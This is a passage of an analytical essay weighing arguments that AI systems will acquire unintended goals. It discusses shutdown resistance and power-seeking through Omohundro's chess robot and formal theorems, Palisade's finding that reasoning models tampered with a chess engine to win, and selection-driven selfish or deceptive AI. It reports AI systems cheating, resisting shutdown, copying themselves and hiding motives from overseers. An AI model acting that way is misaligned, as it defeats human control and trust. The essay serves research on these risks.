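In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that natural selection had to store its results in about 750 megabytes of DNA, whereas gradient descent adjusts every one of a network's billions of parameters. But they think this difference makes matters worse. A genome has no room for a complete guide to seeming friendly, so the simplest way for evolution to make people who looked like good friends was often to make people who were good friends. A network has room for an enormous number of separate patterns of friendly conversation, so gradient descent could produce an AI that seems friendly without being friendly.

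But the extra room could just as well hold the goal that developers intend. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes this point by comparing AI training to dog breeding. Breeders, like AI developers, choose which behaviour to reward and in what environment, and most dog breeds have turned out fairly safe for people. A language model can also describe in detail what humans want from a companion, a concept that a dog's genome can't contain. The essay concedes that a superintelligent dog might still want a world that humans would not, and that understanding a goal does not guarantee adopting it.

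*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that a language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness very early, from human text, before developers shape most of its conduct. In Yudkowsky's explanation of the human case, evolution produced a taste for fat rather than a desire for fitness because no brain yet had the concept of fitness, whereas a language model already has the intended concept. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, when several goals score equally well, as in the chess example, the one a model acquires would depend largely on what sort of character would behave as the training examples do. Many such characters are decent, but a model that has read about exams and cheating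 also has the concept of a grade, which Qi and colleagues' model seems to have used.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, the more optimistic speaker objects that the comparison with evolution contradicts experience, since engineers routinely train networks for extremely specific tasks and get what they trained for. This experience is good evidence about conditions like those in training, but much weaker evidence about new conditions, where A, B, C and D diverge.

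Yudkowsky and Soares can use the human case as evidence about AI only if gradient descent shares its cause. Pope needs only to show that it doesn't, and the two-level structure of evolution gives him a strong case. If he is right, premise 5 loses one piece of evidence but keeps the others. The CoinRun experiment, for example, involved no genomes and no lifetimes of unsupervised learning. Langosco and colleagues rewarded a single network directly for reaching a coin, and when they moved the coin, the trained network pursued a different goal, which is what Pope says the human case fails to illustrate.

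To show that AI goals will usually turn out well, Pope would also need to show that good rewards in sufficiently varied situations teach the intended goal. CoinRun provides encouraging evidence for this, since changing 2 percent of the levels largely fixed the problem. Pope's practical advice in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". Qi and colleagues' experiment supports him, because their model became dangerous only after training had rewarded it for cheating. The advice is hard to follow, though, because developers have to recognise every bad action that earns a reward, and Qi and colleagues expect this to become more difficult as models improve.

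Yudkowsky and Soares also need more than premise 5 to support their claim that an AI's goals will probably be strange and that humanity will not survive them. Premise 5 is only that the score does not determine the agent's goal, and the logic of the chess example and the CoinRun experiments make that hard to deny. The squirrel and dog examples cannot show how far the goals of capable AIs will stray, because that depends on how varied the training is and on which goals gradient descent finds most easily.

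## The chess robot that resists being switched off

An agent with an unintended goal could still be harmless. A program whose only goal is to play chess, for example, has no obvious reason to hurt anyone. Premise 6 therefore needs a reason to expect conflict even when the goal itself is innocent. The best-known one comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argues in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives an advanced AI system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged. These are *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve its other goals.

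Omohundro chose chess because it sounds safe. An earlier speaker at the same conference, who discussed the ethics of military robots, had suggested that some listeners might wish he were talking about chess machines. Omohundro replied in his own talk, which Self-Aware Systems published as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), that even chess robots could do harm.

### From winning games to guarding the plug

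Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, sets out the steps in more detail, partly in extracts from a paper that appeared in 2014. He imagines a robot with a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how much the robot values it. This robot's utility is higher the more games it wins against good players. The robot is rational, meaning it chooses whatever gives the highest expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. The argument runs roughly as follows.

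1. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a future in which somebody unplugs it has very low utility.
2. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent this.
3. If it believes that one person will keep trying, it has a reason to stop that person permanently. Nothing in its utility function counts against murder.
4. Copies of the robot in different places would make the loss of any one of them less serious, so it has a reason to copy itself.
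5. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. Nothing in its utility function counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them.
6. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would play less chess in future, so it has a reason to resist the change.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that the robot will act on them unless something counteracts them, not that they are animal urges. The robot protects itself because its plans for winning games require it to be running. This requires neither fear nor a history of breeding for survival.

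The chess robot argument assumes a rational agent but doesn't specify how it was made. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, adds that the drives are not restricted to systems that evolved. The argument can therefore apply to an evolved program, but only if selection has already produced a rational agent. The writer James Barrat connects the argument to evolved software in his book *Our Final Invention*. According to Pete's summary in *Could A Chess Computer Take Over The World?*, Barrat worries that genetic programming could produce a self-improving machine whose workings nobody understands. That would make it harder to check whether a program's goals include anything that counts against harming people, but it wouldn't by itself give the program a motive to harm them.

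Omohundro also allows exceptions, which he thinks are rare. A system whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to protect itself, and a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals.

### How many wins resistance is worth

Suppose the robot expects to win 900 of its next 1,000 games. If someone switches it off for good before the first game, it wins none of them. Suppose also that resisting uses up the time for 10 games and works half the time. The expected number of wins is then

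0.5 × 0.9 × 990 = 445.5.

The robot would win no games if it were switched off and about 445 if it kept running. Even if resistance worked only 1 percent of the time, it would gain the robot about 4.5 wins on average. A failed attempt would leave the robot no worse off than not resisting.

The conclusion depends mostly on that zero, and small changes to the situation can remove it. In the table below, the robot still forgoes 10 games to resist, and resistance still works half the time.

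| Situation | Expected wins if it complies | Expected wins if it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is about to switch it off for good | 0 | 445.5 |
| A repair takes as long as 50 games but raises its success rate to 95 percent | 902.5 | 892 |
| There is only a 1 percent chance that anyone will use the switch, and it must prepare its resistance now | 891 | 886.5 |
| An equally strong program will take its place, and it values that program's wins as much as its own | 900 | 891 |
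| Its utility function subtracts 500 wins for interfering with the switch | 0 | −54.5 |

The robot resists only in the first situation. Omohundro recommends something like the last, since he wants designers to add terms to the utility function that make a system consider other people. But if the robot expected to play 2,000 games instead of 1,000, resistance would be worth 895.5 wins before the penalty, and a penalty of 500 wins would no longer deter it. Designers also can't simply add a term to an evolved program's utility function, because nobody writes that function.

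### Goals that end with the game

The robot's motive also depends on how far into the future its goal extends. Suppose it wants to win only the current game and has a 90 percent chance of doing so. Switching it off mid-game would reduce its expected wins from 0.9 to zero. Resistance that works half the time would preserve about 0.45 of a win on average, if it takes no time away from the game. The robot therefore has a motive to resist, but a person can remove that motive by waiting until the game is over. The robot could still use more computing power during the game, but it has no use for money that arrives next week.

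Omohundro answers this in a passage that Pete quotes from Barrat's book. He imagines a robot that has just finished its best possible game and is about to turn itself off permanently. It might use enormous resources to check whether it really played the game or somebody tricked it.

The reasoning is valid, but the motive is very weak. If the robot is 99.99 percent sure it won, checking can gain it at most 0.0001 of a win, and only if it could do something about a bad answer. A robot that values nothing else would take even that gain. But a penalty of 0.001 of a win for running past the end of the game would be ten times the largest possible gain. Pete reasonably calls the scenario far-fetched.

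A program whose goal is to name the best move in a position has even less reason to resist being switched off, because it has nothing left to achieve once it has answered. Before then, it might have a reason to finish its calculation or get more computing power, but only if it can choose how to do so, which a program that runs a fixed calculation and prints the result can't.

Selection does not necessarily determine which of these goals an evolved program has. In Muller's Chessiverse, playing one game well doesn't require considering the next, so a program whose goal is to win only the current game would score the same as one whose goal is to win as many as possible. The single-game goal is perhaps more likely there, because a program can have it without representing any other game. This is less reassuring for agents trained on tasks lasting days, since those tasks reward planning far ahead.

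### Whether a chess program can care about its plug

Ordinary chess programs don't behave like Omohundro's robot. Stockfish plays far better than any human and has never tried to stop anyone from closing it. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that it never could, because people define the set of possibilities that a chess program searches, and that set contains only positions and moves. The program's goal has meaning only within that set. More computing power lets the program search more positions, but it can't add threats against the operator to what it searches.

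The post also denies that current programs have goals in the way people do, whether they use hand-written rules, neural networks or evolution. Its main objection doesn't depend on this point, because it accepts for the sake of argument that talking about programs' goals may be useful.

This objection is right about programs like Stockfish, which predict only what happens on the board. An evolved chess player of that kind would not resist shutdown, however well it played. Omohundro's argument needs more than playing strength, which is easy to miss because he opens by asking what harm could come from building a chess-playing robot.

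The post argues that it begs the question to reply that a program could be given a wider set of possibilities. If somebody teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent.

But a result that surprises no one could still be dangerous. The drone comparison also makes the danger look easier to foresee than it may be. Somebody deliberately gave the drone the ability to kill, whereas an assistant that can write programs and send messages has very general abilities, and its developers may not have thought of every way to use them. The post expresses doubt that a completely general set of possibilities makes sense, but an agent doesn't need one as long as it can predict that a certain action would keep it running.

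### Goals, costs and consistency

More money and power would help people achieve their goals too, yet most people don't try to seize everything. Omohundro partly answers this objection by comparing the robot to a human sociopath fixated on chess. Most people care about many things, including other people, and live among laws and neighbours that deter theft. The robot cares only about chess and has no reason to obey a law except to avoid the consequences.

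This explains why people differ from the robot, but not which of them an AI will resemble. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that showing power would help an agent reach a goal doesn't show that the agent will pursue power. Agents have several goals and don't always sacrifice all the others for one. To predict a catastrophe, one would have to show that an AI would value power so highly, and care so little about the consequences, that it would be willing to disempower humanity to get it.

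Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar point about himself. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. One could object that an advanced AI might find wealth much easier to get. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks would be small already assumes something about what the AI wants. That seems partly right, because how much an agent minds spending a day on a task depends on its desires, but how long the task takes also depends on its ability.

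Another objection is that evolved programs need not be rational in Omohundro's sense. A common argument for expecting rationality is that inconsistent agents lose out. Suppose a program prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will give up one point for each exchange it prefers. After three exchanges, a trader could return it to the option it started with, but with three fewer points. Selection should remove such programs. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions this argument but is sceptical of it. One reason for doubt is that selection penalises only the inconsistencies that lose points in its tests, and a chess program is never tested on such trades. Leela's network is extremely strong at chess, although it sometimes represents a winning line but plays a different move.

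Omohundro thinks that self-improving systems will treat their own inconsistencies as faults and gradually remove them. Only a system that can redesign itself could do this, and an evolved chess player can't. But the shutdown example doesn't require perfect rationality. An agent with inconsistent preferences may still see that it can't finish a task if someone switches it off, and act on this some of the time. Its inconsistency makes its behaviour harder to predict, but not necessarily safe.

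### A proof about taking resources

Several researchers have tried to replace Omohundro's informal reasoning with mathematics. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide a simple universe into regions. A single agent acts in every region, and some of its actions produce resources it can use in other regions. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of all the regions. They ask what happens to a region whose state the agent doesn't care about, such as the one where people live.

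Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without taking anything from this one. Let b be the utility that it could get there with this region's resources, and let Δ be the most that the state of this region could matter to it. They prove that if taking the resources pays for itself and

b > u + Δ,

then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. If the agent is indifferent to the region, Δ is zero and any improvement elsewhere is enough.

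Their example is a universe made of binary digits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, which destroys that digit, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Suppose its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in its own region, which contains four 0s, and the human region contains four digits that don't affect its score. Using only its own region, it can score at most 2, by burning two digits and changing the other two. If it burns the human region instead, it gets enough energy to change all four of its own digits and scores 4. The theorem guarantees that it would still take something from the human region if that region's state could affect its score by up to 1.9 points. If the state could affect its score by 3 points, the theorem would no longer guarantee this.

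Caring about the human region doesn't necessarily protect it either. An agent that wants 1s there will burn the remaining 0s or turn them into 1s, whatever the people who live there would prefer. In the model, the agent trades only while trade gets it more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this result to answer the suggestion that intelligent machines would find it better to trade with people.

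The theorem assumes that the agent always finds the best possible plan, which would require near-omniscience in a realistic environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the model may therefore reveal little about what a limited program would discover. The model also treats the agent as separate from the universe, so it represents self-preservation only crudely. The proof makes Omohundro's claim about resources precise, but the danger follows mostly from the assumptions that the agent wants as much of something as possible and can take what it needs without losing more than it gains.

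### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses shutdown more directly. It uses a standard reinforcement learning model called a Markov decision process. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, its action affects the next state, and each state gives it a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The paper examines what the best policy would do if nobody knew which states carried the rewards.

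Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leaves it in the off state forever, or go to any of three other states and stay there. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and only 6 of them give the off state the highest reward. In the other 18, or 75 percent, an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time avoids shutdown. Most assignments favour staying on because it gives the agent more states to choose from. With 999 other states instead of three, the agent avoids shutdown in 99.9 percent of cases.

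Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over the possible rewards. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V(s) is the most total reward the agent can get from s onwards. In this total, a reward t steps away counts only γᵗ as much as one now. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of the off state is ½. For a state from which the agent can choose any of n states and stay there, it is n/(n + 1), which is 0.75 for three states and 0.999 for 999.

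Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. If stepping left leads to a ghost and ends the game, most possible reward functions favour stepping right, because a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. They conclude that agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

That result depends on strong assumptions. It describes optimal policies, while trained programs are rarely optimal in complicated environments. It also requires an agent that optimizes only its long-run average reward, so it does not cover a robot whose goal is to win one game. Other results cover agents that give more weight to near-term reward, but those require symmetries that environments seldom have.

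More importantly, the result counts every distribution of rewards equally, which isn't how people or selection produce goals for AI systems. If developers usually produced one of the six cases in which the off state is best, the other eighteen would hardly matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect that it may be hard to find ones that don't favour harmful power-seeking.

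### Two tests with random desires

Gallow and Tarsney both ask what a rational agent would do if its desires were random, but reach different conclusions. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He assigns a random value for her to each possible world, independently of the others and with the same average. He finds that if Sia faces a single choice between allowing shutdown and resisting it, each option is equally likely to be the better one for her, because for every set of desires that favours resisting, there is another that favours complying.

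He does find three biases in Sia's choices. One is that, with three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Another is that she is more likely to make choices that allow further choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, offered one a day. If the ten prizes have independent random values from the same range, today's is the best one time in ten, so she waits 90 percent of the time.

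Sia's bias is towards facing further choices, which is not quite the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the sequence of choices, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Gallow argues that, other things being equal, her bias makes her more likely to play.

The remaining bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can keep them and then choose between two outcomes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two random values instead of just one. If all three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this item on Omohundro's list, denying that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

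Gallow found no similar bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such. He concludes that the argument at best weakly supports the claim that superintelligence will lead to catastrophe by default.

Tarsney defines power by the range of results an agent can bring about. More exactly, he compares sets of *lotteries*, which assign a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If that position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival fits this definition fairly well. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living one could usually get the same result by doing nothing, so staying alive adds options without removing any.

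The two philosophers disagree largely because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney's agent can reach the same outcome by either route, so an extra option can't make it worse off. Gallow lets Sia care about which choice she made, so "won after resisting" and "won after complying" are different outcomes, and she might dislike the first. Omohundro stipulates that his robot cares only about wins, so Tarsney's description fits it better. A real AI system that has learned to value honesty or obedience may be more like Sia. If Sia's desires are random, though, she is as likely to enjoy resisting as to dislike it.

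Tarsney's own conclusion is limited, because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and he proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. The first position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one to ½ and leaves the rest at ⅙ each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the other three does better in the first position, where it is certain to get what it wants, than in the second, where its chance is ⅚. An agent that wants only one particular outcome does better in the second, where its chance is ½ rather than ⅓.

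Tarsney thinks the argument predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is dangerous and uses up resources, it may predict rather little. An agent can also want power without wanting to take it from others, because power need not come at somebody else's expense. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever any one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the toppings, and nobody has lost any. Real conflicts are usually harder to settle.

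Together, these results support a weaker version of premise 6, that some agents would have reasons to resist people. Those reasons are strongest for an agent that wants as much of something as possible over a long period, doesn't mind how it gets it and expects resistance to work. None of the proofs shows that selection usually produces such an agent, so the word "would" in the premise is too strong as a prediction about capable agents in general.

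### Reasoning models at the chessboard

Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems, came close to testing the Utrecht objection in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025). They asked language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine.

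Time magazine reported in February 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 percent, without any hint from the researchers. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 percent of its games. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. All of these models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to what newer ones would do.

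The study shows that a system playing chess can look for ways to win other than chess moves, if it can act outside the board. The Utrecht post is still right about Stockfish, but its argument does not cover a language model that can edit files. The study is much weaker evidence about goals. The researchers had asked the models to win, so a model might have tampered because it wanted to win, because it took the request too literally, or because it was imitating accounts of hackers in its training data. Cheating in a game also does not show that a model wants to keep running after the game ends.

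Behaviour closer to Omohundro's argument could be just as hard to interpret. He expects rational systems to seek information that serves their goals, even by breaking in to get it. Suppose an agent broke out of a test to learn how the test was scored. That knowledge would help the agent whether it wanted a high score, wanted to finish its task, or wanted to pass so that it could do something else later. The break-out alone would not show which of these goals, if any, the agent had.

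## Selection among AI systems when nobody sets the test

Omohundro's robot protects itself because it predicts what would happen if somebody switched it off. Programs that predict nothing could also become hard to remove. In open-ended evolution, which has no fitness function, any trait that helps a program copy itself tends to spread. A paper published in 2023 applies this reasoning to the whole AI industry and concludes that competition will produce selfish machines. Much older experiments with self-copying programs give some idea of what this kind of selection favours.

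### Darwin and Tierra

In August 1961 V. A. Vyssotsky invented a game in which programs competed for a computer's memory. Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971), a letter by Vyssotsky and fellow players M. D. McIlroy and R. Morris, gives the rules. Each player wrote a species of program, and copies of every species went into the same area of memory, which usually had 10,000 locations. The program in control could check what occupied a location through an umpire program, kill the program there, or copy itself into free space. If it checked a location that another program had protected, control passed to that program. The last surviving species won.

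Morris ended the game within a few weeks by writing a species that was too lethal for the others. His program probed a short distance into each program it found. If the attack worked, it used the same distance on its next target, and if it lost control, it tried another distance. Its copies started with a distance that had already worked. Apart from that distance, copies in Darwin did not vary. New designs came from the players, who studied one another's programs after each game and rewrote their own.

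Tierra, an artificial world from the early 1990s, added random mutation. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a simulated computer with room for about 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote the first program himself, which has 80 instructions and only copies itself.

1. The program finds the markers at its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
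2. It asks for a free block of memory of that length.
3. It copies itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
4. It divides. The copy gets its own simulated processor and starts to reproduce, and the parent begins another copy.
5. Tierra runs each program for a short time in turn.
6. When the memory is about 80 percent full, a procedure called the reaper starts to delete programs. It mostly removes old programs and those that make many errors.
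7. Tierra flips bits at random, typically one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, and fewer elsewhere in memory.

In Tierra, a single flipped bit can turn a self-copying program into a parasite. The program marks its end and the start of its copying routine with different short patterns, and the mutation makes the second pattern identical to the first. The mutated program then measures itself only up to the copying routine, a length of 45 instructions, so its offspring lack that routine. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but Tierra lets programs run, though not overwrite, code in one another's memory, so they use a neighbour's copying routine. They have less to copy, so they have an advantage while there are enough hosts nearby. When hosts become scarce, the parasites fail to find a copying routine, make errors and die, and the hosts recover.

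Programs of 79 instructions evolved resistance to these parasites, and parasites of 51 instructions then evolved that overcame it. Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. Later programs could reproduce only beside similar programs, and cheats of 27 instructions occupied the space between them and took over their processors.

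The programs exploited one another because Ray's rules allowed it and because those that did so left more copies. Ray did not design this behavior, and nothing suggests that any of the programs predicted the effects of its actions.

Evolution also made the programs more efficient. Ray's first program has 80 instructions and takes 839 processor steps to copy itself. Under settings that favoured short programs, evolution produced one with 22 instructions that takes 146 steps, a 5.75-fold improvement. Most of this came from having less to copy, since the evolved program is about 3.6 times shorter and uses about 1.6 times fewer steps per instruction. Much of the original could be removed because 48 of its instructions only marked places in the code.

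A much longer run produced a more impressive program, which copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, so it had to check whether it had finished and return to the start less often. Human programmers use the same technique and call it unrolling the loop. The program had also evolved a way to double its share of processor time, which let it make more copies of itself. Unlike Omohundro's robot, it had no goal that more computing power would serve.

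Nobody scored these programs, but Ray influenced what evolved by the way he divided processor time. If every program gets an equal turn on the processor, short ones have an advantage. When he made each program's turn proportional to its length, programs of 400 to 800 instructions came to dominate. When he favoured long programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Whoever builds an artificial world has a good deal of influence over which programs succeed in it, even without choosing a fitness function.

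Ray ran Tierra on a simulated computer partly for safety. Code that evolved directly on real machines might produce viruses that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. Tierra's programs are just data outside the simulation, so they can't run there.

### Agents that evolved without training

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. The work, done at Harvard's Kempner Institute, used populations of more than 60,000 agents in a world made of squares. Each agent has its own small network, with about 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, which takes in what the agent senses and selects an action, such as moving, eating or reproducing. An agent needs water, energy and "biomass", the material from which it makes offspring. Its offspring inherit its parameters with random noise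 added. Aaron Walsman, who leads the project, says in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation".

The researchers varied the agents' senses, the terrain and the size of the world, from 64 by 64 squares to 1,024 by 1,024. In one set of experiments, the world was a beach beside an ocean. Agents that could sense only their own state and the square they stood on sometimes wandered inland, failed to find the water again and died. Their biomass stayed on the land, out of reach of the others. In a typical run, almost all the biomass ended up on land, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

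Agents with a compass began similarly, but in a typical run some of them started travelling inland after about 150,000 steps, eating the biomass that dead agents had left there, and returning to the water. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population then stayed fairly stable until the run ended at two million. This behaviour emerged in all four runs at every world size of at least 256 by 256 squares. It emerged less consistently in smaller worlds, where populations were also more likely to die out. Walsman attributes the difference to large populations having more time to recover from an early disaster.

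In other experiments, agents could attack each other. Agents that could see nearby squares spent less time moving and more time eating. They attacked fairly rarely, but about 75 percent of their attacks killed another agent, whose resources the killer could then eat. Bejjani and colleagues interpret this as specialised predation. Blind agents in large worlds sometimes had high kill rates too, apparently because they gathered in dense clusters, which makes the comparison between the two groups less clear.

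This is good evidence that useful behaviour can evolve from random networks when nobody rewards it. It is weaker evidence about agents in the sense of premise 4. The networks have no memory, and travelling inland and back may require only a few reflexes that respond to the compass and the agent's water supply. Predation was possible only because the researchers had included an attack action and let agents eat the resources of the dead. None of this is close to general capability, and the researchers don't claim that it is.

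### Hendrycks's argument about competition

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves as companies and states compete. His argument has five main steps.

1. Natural selection acts on any population that has variation, inheritance and variants that spread at different rates.
2. AI systems will meet these conditions. There will be many different ones, developers will base new systems on old ones, and people will copy or imitate the successful ones.
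3. Competition will push companies and states to give AIs more decisions and less supervision, so human intentions will have less influence on which AIs spread.
4. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own characteristics at the expense of others.
5. The mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate will mostly fail to protect people from AIs.

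He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of them if they are also more intelligent than we are.

The conditions for natural selection are easy to meet, and AI development arguably meets them already. Hendrycks illustrates the role of competition by imagining a company whose AI has produced good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year. The company may find it cheaper to just ask for a new campaign and stop checking the details. A rival that keeps checking everything will have higher costs.

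Two of his examples show how selfishness could then spread. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it may sometimes earn its owner more money. An AI that is closely integrated into a company's daily work is also more likely to stay in use than one that is easy to remove. Neither AI has to want to survive, so in this respect the argument relies on a weaker assumption than Omohundro's.

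Hendrycks considers several reasons why selection might favour kindness instead. Animals often help their relatives, but people and AIs are not related. Animals and people also help those who can return the favour, but an AI far more capable than any human might gain little from our help. He has more hope for deliberate measures, such as incentives and institutions that restrain selfish AIs. His conclusion is a prediction about what happens if people don't counteract these pressures strongly enough.

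### Dogs, aircraft and AI

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The conditions in Hendrycks's first step are general enough to cover dog breeding, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders chose dogs with those traits. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses, is what tends to produce selfishness, and meeting the general conditions doesn't show that selection will be blind.

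They describe the difference as one of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Evolution is most Darwinian when offspring closely resemble a few parents, small random changes provide the variation, and no intelligent being directs the process. AI development differs on each of these points. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a system can descend from many others. Engineers often redesign large parts of a system at once, and they usually have some idea of what a change will do. Most importantly, people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. Biologists usually consider a species domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard today's AI systems are domesticated.

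Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army might select AIs for how well they kill. But if customers, regulators and developers all penalise signs of selfishness, a selfish AI will be at a disadvantage.

Hendrycks would answer that competition overrides these preferences. Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to show that it need not. Airlines have competed hard for decades while flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and accidents are expensive. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power.

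These examples show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. Hendrycks accepts that competition has sometimes improved safety, and his argument doesn't depend on denying it. The comparison also works best where faults are easy to notice. Plane crashes are widely reported, and engineers can usually find the cause. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor and is much harder to understand. They answer that breeders selected successfully without knowing about DNA. That is true, but they also mention that breeding sometimes made crops such as potatoes poisonous.

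### What would defeat the reply

The reply fails if AI systems escape from human control and copy themselves with some variation. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that it would be very dangerous. Selection would then favour whatever helped the systems survive and spread, as it did in Tierra. People could cause such an escape by mistake or on purpose. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines a military project in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that makes their offspring.

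They also argue that highly intelligent AIs would probably plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This may be right, but it is not very reassuring. Dogs became gentle because breeders wanted gentle dogs. If AIs chose their own successors, the result would likewise depend on what those AIs wanted, and under premise 5, their training may not have determined this.

A less dramatic possibility is that people keep control but can't see what they are selecting. An AI that understood that people reject selfish systems might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that this is circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to want to hide it. They add that a Darwinian version would need deception to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

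The argument is circular if it assumes an AI that schemes to survive, but selection can favour misleading behaviour without any scheme. Ofria's organisms passed his test without any motive to deceive him. The case shows that controlling reproduction isn't enough if the person in control selects by appearances. It doesn't show that AI developers would fail, because the organisms varied blindly and Ofria eventually found a better test.

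### AIs that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, examines a case between Hendrycks's and that of Boudry and Friederich. In his model, AIs design their successors, but people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. This amount is the program's fitness. In each generation

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t), summed over all programs m.

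Here yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, fₘ is its fitness, and Qₙₘ is the probability that m designs program n as its successor. People control f, while Q depends on the programs. Designs never return to an earlier state, so the possible programs form a tree that branches forever.

In biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem guarantees that average fitness rises if there is no mutation. Harris shows that it needn't rise in his model, even though people give more resources to better programs. Suppose that every program designs exactly one kind of successor, and each is worse than the last. Rewarding good programs then doesn't help, because there is no better line for people to choose.

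A program's own fitness can be a poor predictor of its long-term success. Suppose one program has fitness 10 but all its descendants have fitness 2, while another program and all its descendants have fitness 3. After three generations, the first has left 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 units of descendants and the second 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. After four, the second leads 81 to 80, and its lead keeps growing. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a program's descendants its *lineage exponent*.

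Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable level if two conditions hold, though they may not be necessary. First, fitness has an upper limit. Second, every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies.

Suppose the limit on fitness is 10 and η is 0.1. A locked line with fitness 9.8 grows 9.8-fold each generation. An unlocked program with fitness 10 has more successors, but at least a tenth of them are locked copies, so the unlocked part grows at most ninefold. Locked lines with low fitness also fall behind. Eventually, almost all the running programs are locked copies with fitness close to the maximum.

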